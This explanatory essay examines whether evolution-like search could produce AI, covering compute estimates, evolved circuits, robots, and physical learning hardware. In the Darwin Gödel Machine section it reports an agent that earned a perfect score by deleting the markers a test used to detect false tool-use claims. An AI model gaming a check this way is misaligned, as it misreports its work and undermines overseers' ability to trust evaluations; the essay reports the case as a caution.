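Human intelligence came from random variation and selection, without a designer. If that process could produce intelligence, people who ran a similar one on purpose might produce it again, much faster. Moravec argued along these lines in 1976, comparing intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too before long.

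Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument from evolution. In the first, evolution's success only suggests that creating intelligence is not extremely hard, and engineers may use any method they like. In the second, engineers would run variation and selection on computers until something intelligent emerged, so they would need enough computing power to match what evolution did. Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

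### What our own existence can tell us

Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had evolved. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It makes our existence poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Our own evolution is poor evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, and how poor depends on an unsettled question in the philosophy of probability. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at the outset, one on which a thousand planets have civilisations and one on which a single planet does. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Every civilisation finds that evolution succeeded on its own planet whichever theory is true, so the odds stay even. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that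 people should also favour a theory in proportion to the number of observers like us that it implies, which makes the first theory a thousand times as likely as the second.

With odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, that bonus would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will object to settling a factual question almost without looking at the facts. People who reject the bonus need evidence that isn't distorted by the selection effect.

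Other clever animals provide some evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Our ancestors had to become intelligent for us to be here, but octopuses did not. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable in intelligence to the non-human great apes.

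Getting from a worm's nervous system to a tool-using animal therefore seems not to have taken extraordinary luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three possible interpretations: human-level intelligence may also evolve easily, the step from a crow's level to ours may be very hard, or the worm's nervous system may by luck have been unusually easy to extend. The lack of a second human-level species on Earth does not help decide among them, because the first such species tends to take over the niche and eliminate its rivals.

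The timing of human evolution suggests that it involved only a few hard steps, meaning steps that would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t grows as tⁿ, so among planets where all the steps succeeded, the share that finished within a fraction x of the habitable period is xⁿ. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period. With 7 hard steps, only 21% of successful planets would have finished that early (0.8⁷), and with 20 steps only about 1%. With so few hard steps, at most one is likely to fall in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

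This method limits the number of hard steps but does not show how hard each one was. A step that takes a trillion years on average leaves the same evidence as one that takes ten billion, because observers exist only on the planets where the step happened early enough. The origin of life, or of complex cells, may have been a fluke. But engineers who build AI do not have to repeat those steps, and the evidence from octopuses and crows covers much of the period in which brains developed. The objection therefore weakens the evolutionary argument without refuting it, and the argument's largest gap is between crows and people.

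### The computation in 600 million years of nervous systems

The literal version of the argument also needs a computer that can do what evolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the best-known estimate of how much computation that would take. ("TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.) She calculated it as follows:

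1. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. Most animals in that time were tiny. About 10²¹ nematodes, a group of small worms, are alive at any moment, and Cotra uses them as the average ancestor.
3. A nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so she allows it 10,000 FLOP/s.
4. All of them together perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

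Shulman and Bostrom based their earlier estimate on insects instead. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly and added a factor of ten for other animals, to get 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes between 1 FLOP/s and 10 billion FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. Simulating all of them for a billion years would therefore take between about 3 × 10⁴¹ and 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom give a lower end that is a thousand times smaller, but it does not follow from their figures. Cotra's estimate is therefore at the low end of the calculated range.

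The world uses about 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year in all forms of energy. The table shows how long different hardware would take to perform 10⁴¹ operations with that supply, if the chips worked at their full rate and nothing else used power.

| Hardware | Joules per FLOP | Years of world energy use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 120 million |
| Chip four times as efficient, the trend for 2026 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 30 million |
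| Best conventional chip, on Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 570,000 |
| Landauer limit, with ten bits erased per operation | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 |

Nobody could do this with present chips, or with any conventional chip that engineers now think possible. The limits set by physical law are much looser. The energy in the last row equals a few years of energy use at the present rate, and the Sun radiates enough energy for even the first row in about three minutes.

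Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to check Cotra's figure by converting the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into operations. Using the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, they got upper bounds of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These agree well with Cotra's figure, but they look too low for upper bounds. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, 600 million years of that sunlight could power about 10⁴⁷ FLOP. A limit near 10⁴⁰ holds only if less than a millionth of the sunlight powered nervous systems. That may well be true, but it is an estimate of how life used the energy rather than a bound. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warn that they had not fully checked it.

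### Bodies and surroundings

All these figures count only nerve cells. Selection acts on whole animals that find food, escape predators and reproduce, so a simulation would also have to compute their bodies and the environment that nature provided. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people, but he doubts Cotra's figure because it leaves out this extra computation.

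Nobody has a good estimate of how much computation it would take to simulate the animals' bodies and environment. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to find one but gave up because they made so little progress. Suppose that simulating a worm's body and the soil around it takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a million times as much as simulating its nerves. The total would then be 10⁴⁷ FLOP, and running that on H100s would take as much energy as the world uses in 120 trillion years. If the simulation had to follow every molecule, the total would be too large to be worth calculating.

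Evolving physical robots would remove the need for a simulation, but evolution would then run at the speed of real life. Shulman and Bostrom think this could take millions of years, even if someone could build robots that survive and reproduce in the wild. They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. A world of puzzles and games would take much less computation to simulate and could reward reasoning more directly. If they are right, 10⁴¹ may still be far too high, but it is not a strict upper bound.

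### The shortcuts available to a designer

Natural selection favoured traits that helped animals leave offspring, and intelligence was only sometimes one of them. Much of the selection was for better digestion, immune systems and defence against parasites, none of which a computer needs. A cleverer animal could also die young by accident, so survival was a noisy test of intelligence. The number of nematodes depends on how much food they have, and there is no reason to think that 10²¹ is an efficient number for a search. A designer can test only for the abilities that matter, make the tests gradually harder, and discard obviously broken variants at once.

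Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that no one knows which. The energy needed to repeat evolution depends almost entirely on which of these is right. If Cotra's figure were cut by 5 orders of magnitude, the computation would still take as much energy on H100s as the world uses in 1,200 years. Cutting it by 10 would reduce that to about four days of world energy use.

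Abandoning blind variation saves even more computation when the designer can calculate gradients. To test separately whether a small increase in each of a model's billion parameters would help, a program would have to run the model a billion times. The standard method of calculating a gradient finds the effect of a small change in every parameter with about as much computation as three runs.

Cotra gives the evolutionary figure a weight of only 10%. Her other estimates assume that people would train a neural network much as they do now, or that machines would need computation closer to what a person uses in a lifetime. The main uncertainty in the neural network estimates is how long a model has to act before anyone can judge its performance.

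| Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Her weight | World energy use on H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 6 minutes |
| Neural network, judged after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 4 days |
| Information in the human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3.5 years |
| Neural network, judged after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 35 years |
| Neural network, judged after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 120,000 years |
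| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 120 million years |

She gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough. All the figures are for 2020 methods, and she expected better algorithms to lower them.

Progress since then suggests that the evolutionary figure is much too high for systems trained with gradients. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a frontier training run of 10²⁶ FLOP equals ten seconds of evolution. Cotra made the same comparison with AlphaStar, a 2019 program that plays the video game StarCraft. AlphaStar used less computation than the world's nervous systems perform in a second, so if engineers were no more efficient than evolution, it should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. But language models have an advantage that evolution lacked, because they learn from text written by people whose brains had already evolved, and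 so get some of the results of evolution from their training data.

A finished genome, like a trained model, takes little energy to copy, however much the search for it used, as one participant points out in the forum discussion *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Writing that into memory at the Landauer limit would take 17 trillionths of a joule.

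### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

These estimates assume that training would eventually succeed given enough computation. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n³. For a problem of size 1,000, that is a billion steps. If the number grows as 2ⁿ instead, the same problem takes about 10³⁰¹ steps, too many for any realistic amount of hardware.

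The proof imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method. It then proceeds by contradiction:

1. Her data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it.
2. Her method only has to find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately slightly more often than chance. If a fraction of all possible behaviours would be appropriate in a situation, the program's success rate must exceed that fraction by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex.
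3. Computer scientists already know a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance to be intractable, given standard assumptions. It supplies labelled examples and a promise that one of two things is true: some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which.
4. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could run it on those examples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such method can exist.

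Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between steps 1 and 4. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on records of human behaviour. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, it would have to work on data with almost any pattern, including patterns designed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A method could use that structure and still fail on arbitrary data.

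He shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with recognising objects in photographs. The mathematics never describes human behaviour, so the same steps would "prove" that this task is intractable too, yet programs have done it well since 2012. The proof would even apply to learning whether an image is brighter than a medium grey.

Defenders of the proof could answer that people can carry out any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as the worst data. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and if the data include the written steps, learning becomes easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, neither a machine nor another person could predict the result.

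Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns, which computer scientists already knew to be infeasible, though he does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable. To extend the theorem to people, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. The theorem also does not apply directly to rerunning evolution, because natural selection never learned from examples of human behaviour.

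### Whether the process has to stop near the human level

The forum post that started the discussion about the genome also suggests that intelligence may level off. It says that evolution brought human IQ to between 50 and 200, and that the maximum might be 210. IQ is a bad scale for this argument because it only ranks people against one another and does not measure distances beyond the human range. But whether intelligence levels off is a reasonable question, since nobody has seen a mind far above ours. One way to approach it is to look at what kept brains from becoming larger or faster.

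Food is the most obvious constraint on brain size. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so doubling its size would raise a person's food needs by roughly 20%, even during famines. Selection favours a larger brain only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and a longer childhood delays those benefits. A company, by contrast, can give a machine more electricity whenever the results are worth the price.

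Birth also constrains brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, and most of its growth happens after birth, while the child is helpless. Biologists disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply does more to limit the length of pregnancy. Neither limit applies to a machine that workers can assemble in a hall of any size.

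Larger brains also have longer connections, so signals take longer to arrive. Axons, the long fibres that carry neurons' outputs, transmit signals faster when they are thicker, but in axons without an insulating sheath the speed grows only with the square root of the diameter. Doubling the speed therefore takes an axon four times as thick, with 16 times the volume for the same length.

Making axons thinner would save space and energy, but Castelvecchi explains in *Faster, Smaller, Better* that random noise prevents this. An axon passes on a signal through ion channels, pores in its membrane. When some open, ions flow in and change the voltage, which makes neighbouring channels more likely to open. Channels also open at random many times a second. In a thick axon, one open channel hardly affects the voltage. A very thin axon has a higher electrical resistance, so the same current changes the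 voltage much more, and a single channel can set off a false signal that travels all the way down the axon.

Using computer simulations, *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (2007) found that axons more than 0.5 micrometres thick conduct signals reliably, while noise becomes important in thinner ones. The thinnest real axons measure about 0.1 micrometres. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* (2013) modelled small sections of a neuron. Sections less than 5 micrometres across fired more than 10 times a second with no input, and the rate rose to 30 times a second below 2 micrometres. Such small sections also seemed to lack room for the mitochondria needed to power this firing. Larger neurons are faster and more reliable but use more energy, as *Solving difficult problems creatively* (2015) points out,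 so evolution could not improve all these properties at once.

Ion channels limit how thin an axon can be, but this limit does not apply to machines. The narrowest wires on a leading chip are less than 20 nanometres wide, a fifth of the width of the thinnest axons, and they carry signals reliably. Heat and signal delay still limit machines, though at much higher power and speed than a brain can manage.

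The known limits on brain size are mostly biological, but that does not prove that a larger or faster system without them would be much more intelligent. The comparison with other apes is encouraging but hard to interpret. A gorilla has 9.1 billion neurons in its cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and a person has 16.3 billion. People build power stations and gorillas use only simple tools, even though people have less than twice as many of these neurons. However, human brains may also be wired differently, and people learn from thousands of years of accumulated culture.

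Where an evolution-like process stops also depends on what it rewards. If programs are scored on how closely they imitate people, they gain nothing by surpassing them. Competition between programs has no such limit, because each improvement produces stronger opponents. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became far better than any person at both. Its progress did not slow down at the human level, although it learned using gradients rather than evolution, and board games are a very narrow part of intelligence.

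### Evolutionary search in software

Programmers have experimented with simulated evolution since the 1960s. Its main weakness was that random changes nearly always break a computer program. Recent systems use a language model to generate the changes instead.

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs, in May 2025. The user supplies a program to improve and a way to score it automatically. AlphaEvolve picks some of the best versions so far and gives them to Google's Gemini models, which generate changes to the code. It then runs and scores each new version and keeps the promising ones for the next round.

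AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where a method based on Volker Strassen's work of 1969 needs 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It also found a better rule for assigning work to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Finally, it found faster code for training Gemini, the family of language models it uses, which shortened that training by 1%.

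The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, applies the same idea to coding agents. Each agent is a language model plus the code that determines which tools it uses and how it checks its work. The agents rewrite that code to produce new agents, and the system keeps an archive of those that still function, including some weak ones that may lead to better ones. After 80 rounds, the best agent could repair 50% of the real software faults in a standard test, up from 20% at the start. One run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

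In the same search, the researchers tried to reward agents for not falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect false claims. Selection favours whatever scores well, so anyone who wants to evolve general intelligence needs a test of it that programs cannot cheat.

Later systems are more efficient and flexible. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) needed only about 150 trial programs to set a record for packing circles into a square. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine's self-modification to the procedure that generates new agents.

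These numbers of trials are tiny compared with anything in nature, because the language models had already learned what working code looks like through gradient-based training on programs and text that people had written. That training cost far more than 22,000 dollars. The results therefore show that selection can add to what a trained model does, but they are not evidence that it could produce such a model from scratch. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite the code around its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model's own parameters never changed.

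## Evolving physical devices instead of programs

Engineers design computer chips so that a program gives the same result on every copy of a chip, despite small physical differences between the copies. Evolutionary search in software can therefore use only the operations that the chip's designers defined. If the candidates are physical devices, and each test measures what a device actually does, selection can favour any physical effect that improves the score, even one that nobody has noticed.

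Human designers give up many such effects on purpose. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) explains that nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit at once, so designers divide the circuit into parts, let the parts affect each other in only a few ways, and build larger parts out of smaller ones. In a passage quoted in *Glamour muscles* (2023), Gordon Pask, a British researcher on learning machines, gave the example of a valve (the forerunner of the transistor), which accepts only an electrical input. If a valve also responds to heat or vibration, an engineer regards that as a fault, but in an evolved device it might be useful.

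### Adrian Thompson's tone detector

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by writing bits into its memory. The circuit had to distinguish electrical tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or a capacitor to time the input. Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task impossible. Each cell of the chip reacts in under 5 nanoseconds, less than 1/20,000 of the duration of one cycle of the higher tone.

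The experiment worked as follows:

1. Thompson used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, in a 10-by-10 corner. Eighteen bits determined each cell's logic function and its connections to its four neighbours, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.
2. A desktop computer generated 50 random strings as the first population.
3. It wrote each string into the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage during each tone.
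4. The score was the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. Thompson calibrated it so that a circuit that merely passed its input through would score zero.
5. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program produced the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, sometimes combining two parents, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each.

The scoring method had to reward very small improvements. In earlier experiments, Thompson had checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1, and those experiments failed.

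The best circuit in the first generation gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 1,100, the output stayed almost perfectly at 5 volts for the lower tone but still largely copied the input for the higher tone. Some later circuits produced waveforms that would look absurd to a digital designer. The last unwanted spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson ran the experiment to generation 5,000.

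To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept each change only if the circuit still worked. Just 32 cells were necessary. Several of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet when he held one of them constant, the circuit almost stopped working. He suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields.

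Later tests explained part of the circuit's behaviour. The circuit showed no activity while its input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, it gave the correct output for the length of the pulse. The unconnected cells lay beside signal paths whose exact delays mattered. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, think the timing may have depended on parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of parts of a chip to store charge. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour.

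The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cool evening. In both cases, the output was no longer steady for one of the two tones.

When Thompson moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that selection would favour circuits that worked on all of them. Such a circuit could not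 use the peculiarities of any one chip, though it might still use unusual effects that all the chips shared.

### How long the tests take

Testing 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, at five seconds per test, takes 1.25 million seconds, or 14.5 days. Thompson reports that the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Writing each circuit into the chip and choosing parents took hardly any time by comparison.

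A larger device has more bits to set, and nobody knows how many more tests it would need. The table is based on the assumption that the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of bits. This is optimistic because it requires that each bit can be improved almost independently of the others.

| Device | Bits to set | Testing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thompson's corner of the chip | 1,800 | 14.5 days |
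| The whole chip | 74,000 | 1.6 years |
| A device described by as many bits as the human genome | 6 billion | 130,000 years |
| A device with one bit for every synapse in a brain | 100 trillion | 2.2 billion years |

A million devices tested in parallel would reduce the last figure to 2,200 years. But five seconds is far too short to test general intelligence. With an hour per test, the last row would take 1.6 trillion years on one device. The genome row looks better because a genome doesn't list every synapse. It guides the growth of a brain that then learns from experience, so each test would also have to include about two decades of growing and learning.

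Some tasks allow much faster tests. If the two tones had been a thousand times higher in frequency, each test could have covered the same number of cycles in 5 milliseconds, and all the tests together would have taken 21 minutes. Thompson therefore expected the method to suit high-speed signal processing. It is very poorly suited to slow skills, such as planning a project or getting along with colleagues.

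### A circuit that became a radio

Paul Layzell, who also worked on hardware evolution at Sussex, built a board on which a computer could connect components in any combination through electronic switches. He used it to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, from ten transistors. The oscillator was meant to run at 25,000 cycles a second without the capacitors that normally set the frequency.

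Ten transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation would have given all the first candidates a score of zero. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a bonus for a steady frequency close to the target. This produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency in 10 of 20 runs.

Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough during the 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high electrical resistance that such a receiver needs at its input. Selection had produced a radio because the score rewarded amplifiers. An agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine similarly got a perfect score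 by defeating a test.

Bird and Layzell report other circuits that relied on their surroundings. One worked only while connected to the oscilloscope that measured it, because current flowed to earth through the instrument. Others stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed an oscillator's frequency by up to 30%.

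Bird and Layzell see the radio as an example of how new senses evolve. The mammalian ear, for instance, contains bones that supported the gills of fish and later propped up the jaw. In a simulation, the programmer has to specify in advance which outside influences can affect a component. Since nobody would have included radio waves from a computer across the room, simulated evolution could not have found them. Bird and Layzell call it "practically impossible" to simulate the evolution of truly new sensors. A simulation of all the electromagnetic fields in the laboratory could in principle have contained the radio, but it would have taken an enormous amount of computation and a complete description of the room.

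### Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear

About forty years earlier, Pask had made a device that developed its own sensors. He put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a current between them. Iron came out of the solution and formed threads where the current was strongest. The threads conducted better than the liquid, so they drew more current, while threads that carried no current dissolved again. Because the total current was limited, more current through one thread left less for the others.

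Pask connected some electrodes to an output and increased the current when the output was what he wanted. Extra current allowed more growth but did not determine its form. Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields all affect such threads, so a structure that responded usefully to one of them could receive more current and survive. In about half a day, Pask trained a dish to distinguish a sound of 50 cycles a second from one of 100. He grew other structures that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

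Cariani (1998), a neuroscientist, explains why this was unusual. Most learning machines receive a fixed set of measurements and learn only how to combine them. If the measurements leave out something essential, more computing can't make up for it, and a person has to add a new sensor. Pask's device found its own "relevance criteria", meaning that it became sensitive to whatever feature of its surroundings affected the reward. Cariani adds that it did so in an extremely limited way.

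The historical evidence is thin. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (Bird and Di Paolo, 2008) relies partly on the memories of Stafford Beer, a management scientist who was present when the first ear grew in 1956 or 1957. He and Pask had hung a microphone out of a window to pick up the traffic in Baker Street. Decades later, Beer could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the device. Few people have followed up the idea since. *Metasensor* (2024) points out that when researchers evolve robots, the sensors usually come from a fixed library that the designer provided.

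### Logic gates in disordered materials

In evolution experiments with materials, researchers usually leave the material unchanged and evolve the voltages applied to it. In 2015 Saurabh Bose, Wilfred van der Wiel and others at the University of Twente scattered gold particles, each about 20 nanometres wide, inside a ring of electrodes. Two electrodes received the inputs, one gave the output, and a genetic algorithm, like Thompson's, adjusted the voltages on the rest. The same random patch of gold could act as any of the basic two-input logic gates, depending on the voltages. An ordinary circuit would need about ten transistors to do this.

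The network worked only below about 5 kelvin, or −268 °C, because at higher temperatures thermal motion overwhelms the effect of single electrons on the particles. By the second law of thermodynamics, removing one joule of heat at 5 kelvin takes at least 59 joules of work in a room at 300 kelvin, so cooling could easily use more energy than the network saves. *Critical nonlinear aspects of hopping transport for reconfigurable logic* (2023) examines gates made in silicon with randomly placed impurity atoms. These gates work at 77 kelvin, where removing one joule of heat takes at least about 3 joules of work.

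Researchers have tried the same approach in other materials. *Discovering Boolean Gates in Slime Mould* (2016) lists a 2004 experiment in which Simon Harding and Julian Miller evolved a tone detector in liquid crystal. Mixtures containing carbon nanotubes can also be trained to compute, but New Electronics' *programmable matter could make evolutionary hardware a reality* stresses that the material does not evolve. The voltages applied to it do not move the nanotubes, and the search finds only existing conducting paths.

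These networks remain very small. *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality* (Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer, 2023) found in computer simulations that adding electrodes improves a gold network, especially if they are close to the output. That helps with designing a better gate, but a useful processor would need a very large number of connected gates. Work on such materials continues, for instance in *Nanoparticle Networks for Neuromorphic Computing* (2026).

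### Evolved robots and machines made of frog cells

Testing a robot takes longer than testing a circuit because somebody has to build the robot first. In 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack avoided most of this work by evolving crawling machines in a simulator and printing the best ones in plastic, so that a person only had to add the motors.

In 2015, researchers in Cambridge and Zurich ran the whole search with real robots. A robot arm glued motorised cubes together to make small crawlers, a camera measured how far each one moved, and a program used the results to choose the next designs. After ten generations of ten crawlers, the fastest moved more than twice as fast as the fastest in the first generation. Building and testing each crawler took about ten minutes. At that rate, running as many tests as Thompson did would take almost five years.

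A more recent British-led project, Autonomous Robot Evolution, combined the two methods. According to OODA Loop, the machines had 3D-printed bodies fitted with ready-made sensors and motors. Evolution could vary the body in many more ways than in earlier work with real robots, but still could not produce a new sensor.

Xenobots are less than a millimetre wide and consist of cells from frog embryos. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Josh Bongard, Michael Levin and Douglas Blackiston used a simulator to evolve body shapes made from two kinds of block, one passive and one that contracted. Blackiston then shaped the most promising designs by hand under a microscope, using skin cells for the passive blocks and heart muscle cells for the contracting ones. Some moved across a dish as predicted. The xenobots lived for about a week on energy stored in their cells, and healed when cut.

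In 2021 the team found that round clusters of frog cells could push loose cells into piles, some of which grew into new moving clusters. This normally continued for at most two generations, but a C-shaped design, again evolved in simulation, extended it to four. Xenobots can repair themselves and make more of their kind, which no chip can do, but those abilities come from the cells. Xenobots have no neurons, and nothing they do resembles reasoning.

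### Physical systems that learn without evolving

Selection is a slow way to adjust a device if someone can calculate a gradient for it. Nobody has exact equations for an unfamiliar piece of matter, but an approximate model can be enough. *Physical Neural Networks with Self-Learning Capabilities* (2024) cites work from 2020 in which H.-C. Ruiz Euler and others measured a disordered device many times, trained an ordinary neural network to predict its output, and used the network's gradient to find good voltages for the device.

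In 2022 Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera, Peter McMahon and others trained three physical systems to recognise handwritten digits: a metal plate shaken by a loudspeaker, a simple transistor circuit, and laser light passing through a crystal. Each input went through the real device, so the measured error included the effects of all the device's imperfections. A computer used a model of the device only to work out the adjustments. With some digital processing, the systems were about 87%, 93% and 97% accurate, respectively.

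Other devices do not need a computer to calculate the adjustments. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania built two identical networks of 32 adjustable transistors. Both networks receive the input, and the output of one is also pushed slightly towards the correct answer. Each transistor then adjusts itself according to the difference between its own voltage and that of its counterpart in the other network. In 2024 the team showed that the device could learn simple nonlinear functions in seconds.

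Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in Nature in 2025, has the best case for saving energy. Light from tiny LEDs passes through a panel that dims each beam by a set amount, which performs a multiplication, and sensors add up the results. Microsoft projects that a large version would use about 2 femtojoules per operation, less than a hundredth of what a leading GPU uses. The existing machine had only 256 weights in its optics, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and handled small tasks such as recognising digits. Its weights came from training on a digital model of the machine, so it provides no evidence that a large network could learn in optical hardware.

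Cultured neurons already have a biological mechanism for learning. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its partners grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on an array of electrodes and connected them to the video game Pong. Signals from the electrodes indicated the ball's position. The cells received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and a random one when it missed. Within five minutes the cells kept the ball in play for longer, though they still played poorly.

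Two results from 2026 go further. In about a week, a programmer trained neurons to play the shooting game Doom on Cortical Labs' CL1, a neuron computer on sale since 2025. The neurons played better than a random player but far worse than a good human one. Ordinary software translated between the game and the cells, so it is hard to tell how much of the learning happened in the neurons. At the University of California, Santa Cruz, researchers trained small clumps of mouse brain tissue to balance a simulated pole. The tissue performed well in about 46% of training cycles with well-chosen feedback, compared with under 5% with random feedback. It lost the skill after a 45-minute rest.

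The energy saving is also smaller than it sounds. At the brain's average consumption, 800,000 neurons use 0.16 milliwatts. A CL1 draws about 30 watts, almost 200,000 times as much, because it has to run its electronics and keep the cells warm, fed and free of waste. A larger culture could share this equipment among more cells, but a brain has 125,000 times as many neurons as a CL1, and the inner cells of thick tissue die without blood vessels.

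### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Thompson's circuit lost accuracy when he moved it a few millimetres, and nobody could have distributed it as a file. This dependence on particular hardware is central to a general argument by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, about the two ways of building learning machines.

Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing because every copy has to perform exactly the same computation, according to the summary of a Hinton lecture in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). People accepted these requirements because they wanted to tell computers exactly what to do, but a computer that learns could do without them. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) describes hardware that uses very low-power analog computation and learns to make use of its own peculiarities.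 But what it learns is useful only on that one piece of hardware. Hinton calls such computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*).

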